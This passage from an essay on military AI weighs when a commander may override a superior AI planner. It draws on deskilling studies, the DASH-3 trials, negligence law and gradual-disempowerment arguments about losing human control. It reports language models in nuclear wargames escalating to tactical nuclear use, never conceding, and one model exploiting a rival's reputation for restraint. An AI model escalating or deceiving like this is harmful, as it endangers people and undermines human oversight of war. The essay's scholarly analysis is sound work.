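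Human Rights Watch thinks a genuine decision requires training, information, time and suitable procedures. The commander at the river could meet this standard and still adopt the AI's plan. She might spend an afternoon on it, ask her engineers about the bridge and her medical officer about the road to the hospital, and conclude that the plan was sound. She would then have considered the deaths it might cause, and she could explain her choice to the soldiers and the town.

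A plan that nobody can understand is a harder case. If the commander adopted the military equivalent of move 37 only because the system had a good record, the AI would be the primary basis for her decision, which Article 36 wants to forbid. She would also struggle to pass a test like the Wisconsin court's, because the AI's recommendation would determine the outcome. She would still have judged that the record was good and covered operations like hers, and that the plan contained no mistake she could see. People rely on experts in this way all the time, and a patient who takes a drug on her doctor's advice has made a decision even if she knows no chemistry. Unlike the patient, though, the commander is risking other people's lives.

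If the town has a right to more than this, it has a right to a plan the commander can explain. That would give her a reason to override a plan she couldn't explain, but she would have to show the people who might die that an explanation was worth 18.5 additional expected deaths. She could often avoid the choice by asking the AI for another plan that her staff could understand. If that plan had 53 expected deaths instead of 51.5, the town and the soldiers might reasonably accept the difference, and the plan would still be far safer than the staff's, which had 70.

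## The case that many justified deferrals add up to lost human control

Suppose an army's commanders follow the AI's plans for twenty years, checking each time that the plan looks sound. The planners who used to draft alternatives retire, and the army doesn't replace them because nobody was using their work. Younger officers have never planned a crossing. Then the AI proposes sending a division through a marsh in the wet season. Nobody at headquarters can tell that the plan is bad, and anyone who suspects it has no other plan to offer.

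Each deferral may have been right, but together they have left no one able to judge the AI's advice or refuse it. An army can lose one of these abilities and keep the other. For example, an experienced commander might recognise a bad plan but have to follow it because her staff can no longer produce another. If this worry is sound, a commander could have a reason to override even a plan she agrees is safer, because following it would make later decisions worse.

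### How right choices can add up to a wrong one

Quinn (1990), in *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, imagined a man who wears a device that passes an electric current through his body. It has settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may move it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never move it down. He can't feel the difference between neighbouring settings, so taking the money seems sensible every week. At the highest settings he is in agony and would give back his whole fortune to return to 0.

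Futility Closet's *The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2013) quotes Quinn's remark that most of us are like the self-torturer in some way, since one more bite won't make us look fatter but very many bites will. *The Problem of Self-Torture* (White 2015) describes the general predicament as one in which a single act does insubstantial harm but repeating it does serious harm over time. Quinn advised choosing an acceptable stopping point in advance and keeping to it, even though one more step will still look attractive then.

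The man with the device is better placed than an army. He gets the money and suffers the pain himself, whereas the soldiers a deferral saves today are mostly not the people who will die when nobody can correct the AI. He can also read the dial, but a commander may not know how many deferrals came before hers or how much skill the army has lost through them.

Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, gives a simpler case of two acts that are each permissible alone but not together. Susan can defuse a bomb by cutting its red wire or its blue wire, but if she cuts both, it explodes. Each cut is safe only if she leaves the other wire alone. Huemer accepts the principle that if each of two acts is appropriate whether or not one does the other, then it is appropriate to do both. Susan's cuts don't meet that condition, and neither do deferrals if each one makes the next more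 harmful.

He treats the case differently for someone who holds that no number of lives could outweigh human control over war. She could hardly forbid every deferral that might destroy that control, so she might allow any deferral with less than a 5 per cent chance of doing so. If each deferral had an independent 1 per cent chance, she would have to allow them all. Yet the combined chance of losing control would be nearly 6 per cent after six deferrals and 63 per cent after a hundred.

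Huemer's own example is an absolute ban on knowingly punishing the innocent. A country that holds enough trials will almost certainly punish somebody innocent, however sure each jury has to be to convict. Huemer uses such results to object to theories that give any consideration infinite weight. He recommends giving such a consideration a large but finite weight, reduced in proportion to the chance that it applies. On that approach, the army has to weigh the small chance of losing control through each deferral against the lives that deferral saves.

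### A hundred deferrals

An invented example shows how the losses could mount. An army faces 100 decisions, and following the AI saves 10 lives each time in the operation at hand. But the *n*th deferral also leads to the loss of *n*/5 lives in later operations, because officers have lost some skill and the army has come to depend more on the system. The tenth deferral leads to the loss of 2 lives, and the hundredth to the loss of 20. After *N* deferrals, the army has saved 10*N* lives and lost *N*(*N* + 1)/10.

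| Deferrals | Lives saved at once | Lives lost later | Net lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 250 | 65 | 185 |
| 50 | 500 | 255 | 245 |
| 75 | 750 | 570 | 180 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,010 | −10 |

Each commander sees only the 10 lives she can save by deferring, so all 100 defer, and the army ends up slightly worse off than if it had never used the AI. The army would have done best to stop at 49 or 50 deferrals, because the fiftieth causes as many deaths as it prevents.

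If the later deaths count, the commanders after the fiftieth were not right to defer. Deferring only seemed right because they left those deaths out. This makes the example more like pollution than like Quinn's puzzle. A factory owner who considers only her own profits will pollute too much, and the usual remedy is a rule that makes her consider the people downstream.

The result depends on the deaths occurring outside the operation in which the commander defers. If they occurred in the same operation, the hundredth commander would see that deferring saved 10 people and killed 20, and she would refuse. The result also depends on the number of deaths per deferral growing. If every deferral caused 10.1 deaths, the total would still be 1,010, but even the first deferral would kill more people than it saved, so the practice would be harmful from the start rather than becoming harmful later. If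 every deferral caused 5 deaths, the army should defer every time.

The rate of growth matters just as much. If the *n*th deferral caused *n*/10 deaths instead of *n*/5, all 100 deferrals together would save a net 495 lives, and every one but the last would prevent more deaths than it caused. Officers' loss of planning skill would also cause no deaths if the AI never failed, never went out of action and never met an enemy who had worked out how to fool it. The argument therefore needs evidence that reliance on AI erodes skill in ways that eventually matter, and that the loss grows.

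### What happened to doctors who used AI

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for spotting growths in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. They looked only at colonoscopies done without the software, 795 from the three months before its introduction and 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

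Before they had the software, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients. After its introduction, they found one in 22.4 per cent when they worked without it, a fall of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study compared two periods without randomising patients, so something else may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, almost doubling the number of colonoscopies. The patients also differed somewhat between the two periods. Adjusting for age and sex did not remove the effect, but the largest falls were at centres that had started with unusually high rates, which might have dropped anyway.

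In the study's second period, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients when they used the software and 22.4 per cent when they did not. Even the higher figure was no better than the 28.4 per cent they had achieved before they ever used the software. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the software's benefits by comparing it with doctors whose skills had already declined. An army trying to show that an AI is superior could make the same mistake if it compared the AI's plans with those of a staff that had stopped practising. The old staff would then also have saved some of the 10 lives that each deferral seemed to save.

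Later work is more reassuring. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI software, then with it, then without it again. They measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors' rate was 28.3 per cent at the start, 26.7 with the software and 27.2 after losing it. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 per cent to 39.5 with the software, then fell to 36.3 without it. Neither group did significantly worse at the end than at the start.

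The two studies may both be right. The Polish doctors were still using the software on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. Their study could have missed a small lasting effect, since three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. They also discuss *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, a three-year, single-centre study in which unaided detection did not decline, although the doctors may have improved with experience over that time. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill only in the Polish study and calls it "an early signal".

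None of this work shows that each further use of the AI reduces officers' skill more than the last, which the example of the 100 deferrals assumes. If the whole loss came in the first few months, an army that had already suffered it would have no reason to stop at 50. An army could also accept some loss if its officers regained their skill after a few months without the AI, as long as it had those months before it needed the skill.

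### Losing moral judgement

Planning a campaign requires more than spotting growths on a screen. An officer who has organised evacuations may notice at once that a plan leaves a hospital's patients behind, while one who has only approved plans may not think to ask about the hospital. Ringquist and Thompson (2026), who teach at the US Army's Command and General Staff School, fear in *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* that officers will lose this judgement. They draw on Aristotle, who thought that people acquire practical wisdom by deliberating and acting, much as they become brave by doing brave things. In the same way, an officer who defers to software every day forms a habit of deferring.

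They think this can happen even if the AI makes better decisions. Their worry therefore differs from automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking), which does harm when the output is wrong. They don't want officers to do without AI, and say that someone who routinely ignored useful tools might lack prudence. Their argument is philosophical, though, and they offer no measurements of officers before and after using AI.

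Speed could make the habit of deferring form sooner. Ringquist and Thompson report that in 2025 the goal for AI-assisted targeting was 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, an army would get through 100 deferrals in six minutes. These decisions are about targets, not whole plans, but officers who spend a war approving targets at that pace get little practice at weighing decisions.

In *AI-optimized violence and the suffocation of moral and political wisdom*, Renic (2026) similarly worries that when leaders decide whether to go to war, AI may draw them towards questions that can be answered with numbers. Before NATO intervened in Libya in 2011, good software would surely have predicted, correctly, a quick military victory, but leaders also needed to ask what would become of the country afterwards. In Vietnam, American officials paid too much attention to counts of enemy dead and too little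 to Vietnamese history and politics.

The Vietnam War supports only part of Renic's case. It shows that officials can let figures replace judgement, but those officials did so without AI, so leaders who plan unaided don't reliably have the wisdom he wants to protect. Renic himself calls the human record "dismal". Showing that AI makes matters worse would require comparing leaders who use it with real leaders who don't.

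### The same worry about society as a whole

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit and colleagues extend the worry beyond armies, arguing that AI could cause an existential catastrophe by slowly eroding people's influence over the main systems of society. No single breakthrough or hostile AI would be needed. Companies and governments would hand over one task after another to AI for ordinary reasons, until society's systems no longer responded to human values and preferences.

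In an army, repeated deferral could weaken a check on the government as well as the quality of plans. A government that needs thousands of officers to plan and fight a war has to keep them willing, and some may refuse to take part in a war they think criminal. If software did most of their work, their refusal would matter less. A count of lives saved per operation would leave this out, because it presupposes that people can still decide what the war is for and when to end it. Someone who values that power for its own sake might want to stop deferring well before the fiftieth deferral.

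*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume AI will progress without interruption while humans gradually lose power. Progress might instead stall, or a disaster might lead governments to restrict AI, and either could stop the process early. A run of failures around the sixtieth deferral might also persuade generals to rebuild their staffs. They would have less chance to do so if the harm appeared only in a major war, after decades in which the AI had handled small ones successfully.

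*Gradual Disempowerment* calls for international coordination, comprehensive regulation, major changes to institutions and more research. These are tasks for governments. A single override at the river would do almost nothing to keep people in control of society, so the commander could not reasonably give human control as her reason for adding 18.5 expected deaths.

### Whether soldiers should die to keep commanders in practice

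Defenders of the thesis can object that a commander has no right to use today's soldiers to keep her successors in practice. Strawser's principle supports them, since practice for future commanders does not help the force cross the river. The soldiers in danger would probably be gone before anyone benefited from it. Simpson's campaign-wide version is slightly more permissive, because a campaign may need commanders who can plan when the AI breaks down, but it would not justify practice for another war.

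The usual answer is that institutions often accept harm now to be safer later. Armies hold exercises with live ammunition, knowing that accidents will kill some soldiers, because more would die in battle without the training. Teaching hospitals let junior surgeons operate because otherwise there would be no senior surgeons in twenty years. If banning such practices would lead to more deaths than it prevented, the people at risk can't complain merely that they are running a risk for others.

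The comparison with training partly holds for soldiers. Training with live ammunition may later save a soldier's life, and her army chooses exercises that teach as much as possible for the danger involved. The civilians at the river get nothing in return. An army that caused eight more civilian deaths to improve its officers would be using those civilians for its own purposes, and it could hardly expect them to consider this fair.

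In the example, an army that refuses the hundredth deferral loses 10 people now and saves 20 later. If it refuses the fifty-first, it loses 10 now and saves 10.2 later, and few people would let ten soldiers die for a forecast net gain of 0.2 lives. The case for an override is therefore weak near the supposed best stopping point and becomes stronger only well beyond it. There is no such case if exercises can preserve the same skill without battle deaths.

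Critics may doubt that exercises are enough. Officers who know that the AI will plan the real war may not take a practice plan seriously, and refusing a machine's advice when lives are at stake may take practice. Both concerns are plausible, but nobody has measured them. An army that wants to put soldiers in greater danger for this reason should first find out whether safer kinds of practice work.

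### Rules that could satisfy both sides

The army could also reserve certain decisions for people, such as whether to launch an operation, what it should achieve and when to accept a surrender. These decisions depend heavily on values, and the AI's record of saving lives is least informative there. The rule would address much of Renic's worry with little added danger to the soldiers at the river, because the AI could still plan how to cross. But aims and plans are hard to separate. A general who reserves the decision to attack, but gets every fact and option she considers from the AI, may have little control over that decision. The rule also wouldn't keep her staff able to plan.

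Regular planning without AI deals with that problem more directly. Ringquist and Thompson want officers to learn staff work both with and without AI, partly because they will sometimes have to work without it. A staff could also draft its own plan before seeing the AI's, and the commander would then normally adopt the safer one. This would take time, but it wouldn't lose lives unless the delay was dangerous. If this practice halved the growing harm in the example, the army could follow the AI all 100 times and save about twice as many lives as it would by stopping at 50.

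Practice may not have this effect. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their colonoscopies without the software after it arrived, and their unaided results still got worse. Alternating between aided and unaided work may not be enough if people put less effort into the unaided work. Armies might need to grade the staff's plans and make officers' promotions depend on the grades.

A third rule is the duty to give reasons, which leaves a commander free to override the AI if she can defend her decision. It protects the ability to refuse, and over time the army could learn from the records which kinds of override saved lives. Some overrides would be mistaken, and people would die because of them. The rule could also discourage every override, including the good ones. If a commander has to defend rejecting the AI but never following it, the safest course for her career is always to follow it.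 The army could correct this by also asking for reasons in a random sample of deferrals.

Renic proposes looking for the points at which people can no longer exercise control, including cases where they have lost the inclination to question the system. One way would be to slip plans with known flaws into exercises and count how many the commanders caught. If they caught fewer each year, the army would know that its deferrals were doing more harm, and could increase unaided planning before anyone died. Renic also wants institutions to keep some "slack", or time for people to deliberate even when this is inefficient. A commander who has two minutes to approve a plan can't use her right to refuse it, even if the rule granting that right is well written.

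These rules work best together, and they leave little need for overrides whose only purpose is practice. An army might still order its staffs to carry out their own plans sometimes, and a commander following that order would not be the right person to blame for the extra risk. The commander at the river has no such order, and the staff already got most of the available practice by drawing up its own plan. Carrying out that plan would also show the staff how it worked in battle, but would add 18.5 expected deaths.

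## Whether a commander can know that the AI's plan is better

The commander at the river knows that her staff's plan has 70 expected deaths and the AI's has 51.5, because the example stipulates it. A real commander could only estimate such figures from tests, exercises and past operations, and detecting a difference of this size would take a lot of evidence. Suppose the number of deaths varies from one crossing to the next with a standard deviation of 60. An army would then need about 165 crossings under each kind of plan to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 18.5 deaths at the usual 5 per cent significance level. No army fights 330 comparable river crossings, so most of the evidence has to come from exercises and simulations.

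### The Air Force's experiment

DASH-3, the two-week US Air Force trial, compared human and machine planners in Las Vegas in autumn 2025. Six companies and an Air Force software team brought planning tools, and the human planners came from the American, Canadian and British forces. The problems ranged from routine ones, such as planning an air strike, to obscure ones, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship as it drifted. In the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley reports that 97 per cent of the best machine plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 per cent of the human plans. People typically took about 19 minutes, and the software took less than one.

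Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, qualified the results in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The company whose tool scored 97 per cent had prepared the tool's data by adjusting the spreadsheets and translating the written guidance. The human planners faced problems outside their normal training, under deliberate time pressure, and one had only two years' training and no experience with electronic warfare. They also had to use unclassified approximations of the networks and performance data they knew. Both sides received about 20 pages of briefing, but Ohlund said that people forgot or misremembered parts of it, whereas the computer does not forget.

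Some of these qualifications weaken the result more than others. Officers forget things under pressure in war too, so a good memory is a real advantage. Unfamiliar problems are a bigger concern, because a staff that had practised river crossings for years might do much better than 48 per cent. In a war, somebody would also have to keep preparing the data as new reports arrived, some of them false.

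The comparison favours the software in another way, because it sets the best tool against the human planners as a group. A staff also usually offers its commander more than one plan. If each of three plans had an independent 48 per cent chance of being viable, there would be an 86 per cent chance that at least one was, though the commander would still have to work out which.

The main limitation is that the Air Force measured whether plans were viable, which War on the Rocks explains as whether they could work within limits such as the available fuel and forces. Both plans at the river would get the force across, so both would presumably pass. A system could score 100 per cent on this test even if its plans would save no more lives than the staff's. The ratings also don't show how the plans would have fared against an enemy trying to defeat them. Ohlund said that none of the companies' tools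 was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan that forces can carry out.

An earlier trial, DASH-2, shows how much results can depend on the software version. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that algorithms produced attack plans about 400 times faster than human staffs, but that some wouldn't work. Air University's *Air Force Experiments With AI Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reported that the software was about as accurate as people, and that in one case a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 per cent to over 90. Another adjustment might lower accuracy by as much, so after an update a commander can't simply rely on the previous version's record.

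Later exercises have mostly added evidence about speed and workload. After a trial in May 2026 that combined several tools, Ohlund told DefenseScoop (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*, 2026) that early trends showed much faster decisions but the analysis was still under way. ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another exercise, which collected data on operators' workload.

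### Language models in nuclear wargames

Wargames at least include an opponent. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each turn, both sides chose a move at the same time from a menu that ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Models used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the 21 games. No model made a concession, even when it was losing.

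In the games without a deadline, Claude Sonnet 4 beat the other two models every time by escalating further than they would, while GPT-5.2 held back and lost. The models may have played well at a game that rewarded escalation, so their escalation doesn't show that they were bad strategists.

Later games described in War on the Rocks support this reading. Two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, had a long-standing border dispute. When the AI players chose their own aims, they avoided war, even after the organisers gave Red tactical nuclear weapons. Nuclear weapons were used only when the organisers told Red to settle the dispute on its own terms. However, the organisers ran each version only a few times, and their players wrote their own moves, while Payne's chose from a menu. The organisers say they don't know which of these differences mattered.

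If objectives do drive escalation, a commander needs to know what objectives an AI had been given when it achieved its past results. Good results from an AI told to hold a border would be weak evidence of how it would plan an invasion.

A third study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), by the think tank CSIS and Scale AI, found much less nuclear use. It tested eight models on 151 scenarios with fixed options, 76 of them about escalation. Every model chose nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers to the escalation scenarios, although it chose nuclear threats more often. Part of the gap between this and Payne's 95 per cent arises because the benchmark counted answers, while Payne counted games. The two sides in Payne's games together made about 31 choices per game. If each choice had an independent 2 per cent chance of being a nuclear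 strike, nearly half of the games would include one.

Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times, with the options in random order. In the escalation scenarios, a model gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the prompts. For 24 per cent, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A commander who asked such a system the same question twice might get two different recommendations. She could run it several times and distrust it when the answers varied, but agreement wouldn't prove it right. Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation and also chose nuclear use most often.

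Small changes in the question also change the models' advice. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when they advised North Korea and 10 per cent when they advised the United States. That may reflect real differences in what suits each country. A difference that comes from language alone is harder to defend. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) put nine models in the same fictional crisis and varied only the language. Jensen and colleagues report that some models recommend a strike far less often when they reason in Japanese instead of English.

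None of these studies tested whether a model's plan would achieve the same aims as a human staff's with fewer deaths. The benchmark has no correct answers and no human answers to compare with the models'. In an earlier study that Payne cites, language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but a more aggressive choice isn't always worse.

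Payne's results show that a model's record in one kind of game can be a poor guide to how it will do in another. Claude won all six of its games against the other models without a deadline, but only two of six with one. GPT-5.2 went from no wins in four games to six in eight. An army that had chosen its adviser from the games without deadlines would have chosen the wrong one for a crisis with a time limit. Payne cautions that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal. The commander hardly needs to know which change was responsible, because a real war would differ from the tests in many ways at once.

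An opponent can also use its past behavior to mislead, as an enemy might have done with the convoy software in Iraq. In two of the games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's reputation for restraint just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

Running a simulation thousands of times doesn't remove a bias that every run shares. The organisers of the Red and Blue games compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale. To find the bias, an army has to check the simulation against something outside it, such as the results of real operations.

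### Plans that look wrong to experts

Drawing on AlphaGo's move 37, Simpson expects an AI strategist's greatest advantage to come from plans that officers would reject, which would be a problem for a commander even if the system had an excellent record. If the AI usually proposed what her staff would have proposed, or something slightly better, it would help her only a little. AlphaGo estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human player would have made move 37. In a series of simulated dogfights that an AI pilot won 5–0, it often fired while flying straight at its opponent, which is so dangerous that human pilots are not allowed to do it in training.

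Simpson's military example is a plan that sends a tank into a town where officers would normally send infantry. Tanks are vulnerable in towns because enemy soldiers can attack them from close by. The AI might have found that there were almost no such soldiers there, and that only a tank could break the enemy's hold on a vital bridge in time. If the commander can't see this reasoning, the plan looks like an elementary mistake. She can't judge it by the usual principles of tactics, because it breaks them. Simpson concludes that she can judge the plan only by the system's general reliability.

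But a commander may learn very little about an AI's surprising plans from its overall record. Suppose an AI produces better plans than the staff in 900 of 1,000 exercises, and 50 of its plans look badly wrong to experienced officers. It might be right in 45 of those 50 cases or in only 20, and its overall record would be 90 per cent either way. A commander judging a surprising plan needs the record for surprising plans. AlphaGo could learn which strange moves worked by playing an enormous number of games, each with a clear result. An army would have to use exercises to build a separate record of surprising plans, and collecting 50 cases might take years.

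Real operations would not settle the matter either. Simpson points out that nobody can see what would have happened under the plan that was not used. If the tank is destroyed under one plan, the infantry might have fared worse under the other. An army could learn something about whose plans do better on average by choosing at random between the AI's plan and the staff's whenever they disagreed. It could reasonably do this while it had no idea which was better, but not once it had good reason to think that one of them would lead to more deaths.

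Simpson goes too far, however, in saying that the commander can't assess the proposal. She may be able to check a fact that the plan depends on without understanding the whole plan. If sending the tank makes sense only when the town is empty of enemy infantry, a drone can look for them. This works only if the system discloses its assumptions, so armies have a reason to demand software that does. Checking those assumptions also gives the commander an option besides accepting a surprising plan or rejecting it on instinct.

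### When an override helps

Suppose a commander and an AI face the same 100 equally important decisions, and examiners later establish the right answer to each. The AI is right in 90 and the commander in 80. Both are right in 75, only the AI in 15, only the commander in 5, and neither in the last 5. The commander's best policy depends on the 20 decisions where only one of them is right.

| What the commander does | Right decisions out of 100 |
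|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 90 |
| Overrides the AI at every disagreement | 80 |
| Tosses a coin at every disagreement | 85 |
| Catches 4 of the AI's 5 mistakes, but wrongly overrides it in 3 of the 15 cases where only it is right | 91 |
| Overrides it only when she is right | 95 |

In the fourth row, she gains four right decisions and loses three. More generally, let *s* be the share of the AI's 5 mistakes that she catches, and *t* the share of its 15 successes that she wrongly rejects. Her score is 90 + 5*s* − 15*t*, so her overrides help only if *s* is more than three times *t*. In that row, *s* is 80 per cent and *t* is 20 per cent, so *s* is four times *t*, just above the threshold.

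This gives her a test for any doubt. Before she has one, the odds are 15 to 5, or three to one, that the AI is right. A doubt justifies an override only if it is more than three times as likely to arise when the AI is wrong as when it is right. Unease that she feels about every unfamiliar plan hardly changes the odds. But if her engineers warn her about a bridge, and such warnings are ten times as common when the AI's plan is bad, the odds shift to about three to one in favour of her own plan.

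As the AI improves, a commander's doubt must be a more reliable sign of error to justify an override. If the AI alone were right in 19 of 20 disagreements and the commander alone in the other, her doubt would have to be more than 19 times as likely when the AI was wrong as when it was right. If she caught the one mistake but also rejected one good plan, she would gain nothing overall. Even a skilled commander might therefore have very few overrides worth making against a superior AI strategist.

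On the DASH-3 figures, overriding even a few good plans can cancel the benefit of catching every bad one. Of 100 plans from the best tool, 97 would be viable. A planner who spots all three bad ones and substitutes her own, each with a 48 per cent chance of being viable, gains 1.44 viable plans on average. But if she also replaces three of the 97 good plans, she loses 1.56 on average, which leaves slightly fewer viable plans than if she had changed nothing. This comparison is about viability, not lives, and an expert working on familiar problems would probably beat 48 per cent.

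It would be hard to tell which commanders have good enough judgement. The one who raises the score to 91 makes seven overrides that matter and gets four of them right. Someone who overrode by coin toss would get at least four of seven right half the time. The army would need to watch her over many more than 100 decisions to know whether to encourage her to override.

### What the commander knows and the software doesn't

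The arithmetic favours overrides based on private information, meaning relevant facts that the commander has and the AI lacks. The officer in Iraq who remembered that a road was dangerous had such information. The DASH-3 simulation couldn't fully include the weather, so people announced effects such as airfield closures by hand. If nobody had told the software about a closure, an operator who knew of it would have had an excellent reason to reject a plan that used the airfield.

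An officer who looks at the same data as the AI and reaches a different conclusion is in a weaker position. That may help explain why the probation officers in Huq's account made worse predictions when they overrode a risk-assessment tool, though they may sometimes have known things the tool didn't.

A commander who has information the AI lacks can sometimes share it instead of overriding the AI. If she learns that the enemy has mined the ford, she can tell the AI and ask for a new plan. This is usually better than switching to the staff's plan, because she keeps the AI's advantages and corrects its mistake. She should override the AI when there is no time to ask again, when it can't use the information, or when its new plan still crosses the minefield.

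The commander also has reason to keep independent sources because an enemy may try to deceive the AI. War on the Rocks warns that an adversary could mislead a planning system with decoy formations and false signals, without touching its software. A scout who saw that the tanks on the far bank were made of rubber could expose the deception. But an army that had cut its staff too far might have no scout to send, or nobody with time to read the scout's report.

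A person and an AI working together don't necessarily combine their knowledge well. In the Norwegian colonoscopy study, only the less experienced doctors did better with the software, but noticing that a military plan is wrong takes experience. In DASH-3, according to War on the Rocks, it took experienced operators to catch the hidden assumptions and physical limits that made some machine plans unworkable.

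Officers can also accept plans they should reject. War on the Rocks cites research by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, on how software design can push users to defer to the software. A commander who never overrides the AI has a *t* of zero, but her *s* is also zero, so she scores 90, the same as the AI alone. An army that wanted a higher score would have to make it easy for her to see what a plan assumed and what had changed since the AI made it.

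Most of the published evidence on military planning still describes the machine and the human planners separately. One DASH-3 participant, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, told Henley that some of the software's plans were "about 80% solutions" and a good foundation, but the article gives no score for plans that operators finished from these drafts. After the trial in May 2026, a captain said that the tool let his team complete five or six tasks in the time they had needed for one. That figure measures speed, but a commander deciding whether to override the AI also needs to know how often such teams improve a good plan and how often they make it worse.

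### Rare and very large losses

The example treated all 100 decisions as equally important, but real decisions vary in importance. Suppose most mistakes cause 10 deaths, but one of the AI's five mistakes causes 1,000 because its plan provokes a much wider war. In the 20 disagreements, always following the AI would cause 1,040 deaths, and always overriding it would cause 150. The army would therefore be better off with the commander, even though the AI would be right more often. If she could recognise only that one disastrous plan, she could wrongly override the AI in all 15 cases where only it was right and still prevent more deaths than she caused.

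The number of right decisions is therefore a poor measure of superiority. Expected deaths are a better measure because they give more weight to larger losses. But by the 3/*n* rule, no army will ever fight enough campaigns to rule out a rare disaster.

The commander should override the AI on weaker evidence of a mistake when the mistake could be catastrophic. If wrongly following the AI would do as much harm as wrongly overriding it, she needs to think its plan is probably the worse one. If wrongly following it could kill 1,000 people and wrongly overriding it would kill 10, a probability of just over 1 per cent is enough. But a catastrophe such as a wider war could also result from her staff's plan, so she would have to identify a danger in the AI's plan that the staff's plan avoids, such as an air strike close to the enemy's nuclear missiles.

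## Whether ignoring reliable advice is negligent

A commander who rejects a safer plan has made a mistake but may not be at fault. In the law of negligence, fault depends on how a careful person would have acted with the information available at the time. Negligence is also a wrong to a particular person, as the thesis requires.

Someone who sues for negligence has to prove four things. First, the defendant owed her a duty of care, a duty to take reasonable steps to avoid harming particular people. Second, the defendant breached that duty by taking less care than a reasonable person would have. Third, the breach caused her harm. Fourth, the harm is of a kind that the law compensates. Courts often refuse to recognise a duty of care in combat, so a claim about the river crossing might fail on the first element. The other three elements still help to show whether the commander was at fault.

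Causation can be hard to prove even when the AI's plan would have reduced expected deaths by 18.5. Suppose that plan differs from the staff's only by adding a smokescreen, which saves some people and harms nobody. Of the 50 soldiers expected to die under the staff's plan, 39.5 would have died even with the smoke. The chance that smoke would have saved any one of the dead soldiers is therefore about 10.5 in 50, or 21 per cent. For a dead civilian it is 8 in 20, or 40 per cent. Civil courts normally ask whether the breach was more likely than not to have caused the death, so every family would lose. Causation would be much easier to prove if the two plans used different crossings. A soldier killed at the ford would have had only about a 4 per cent risk of dying at the bridge, so he would very probably have lived.

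Soldiers who survive unhurt have no claim in negligence. On Smith's view, exposing them to extra risk might still have wronged them. Negligence law is therefore a better guide to whether the commander was careless than to whom she may have wronged.

### The tugs without radios

In March 1928, two tugs, the Montrose and the T.J. Hooper, were towing barges of coal from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. A gale rose the next day, and the last barge in each tow sank off New Jersey. The weather bureau had broadcast a forecast of increasing winds on the morning before the gale, and that evening it forecast that they would become "fresh to strong". The tugs' masters heard neither broadcast because their radios didn't work. The radios belonged to the masters, and the company that owned the tugs did nothing to maintain them.

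According to the trial decision, *The T.J. Hooper* (Southern District of New York, 1931), the owners of the coal argued that the tugs' masters should have anticipated the storm and taken shelter. They also argued that the tugs were unseaworthy without working radios. On appeal, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs liable because of the radios (*The T.J. Hooper*, 1932).

Only one shipping line equipped its tugs with radios, so the owner could say it had followed the trade's usual practice. Hand accepted that reasonable care is usually what people in a trade commonly do. But he thought that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires. A suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable, and it gave tugs warnings they could not get any other way.

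The case is mainly about failing to obtain advice, but Hand also had to consider whether careful masters would have acted on it. If they would have ignored the forecast, working radios would have made no difference. He had unusually good evidence that they would have heeded it. Four other tows had put into the Breakwater that afternoon, partly because of the milder morning forecast, and the master of the Montrose admitted that he would have done the same if he had heard the evening forecast. On these facts, a master who heard the evening forecast and sailed on would have been careless too.

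A forecast, however, describes the wind and leaves the masters to decide what to do about it, whereas a superior AI strategist would recommend the decision itself. Hand was also reluctant to second-guess the masters' seamanship. Once the storm broke, they had to turn back or press on, and he treated their choice as final unless it was a plain error.

### Weighing the burden against the loss

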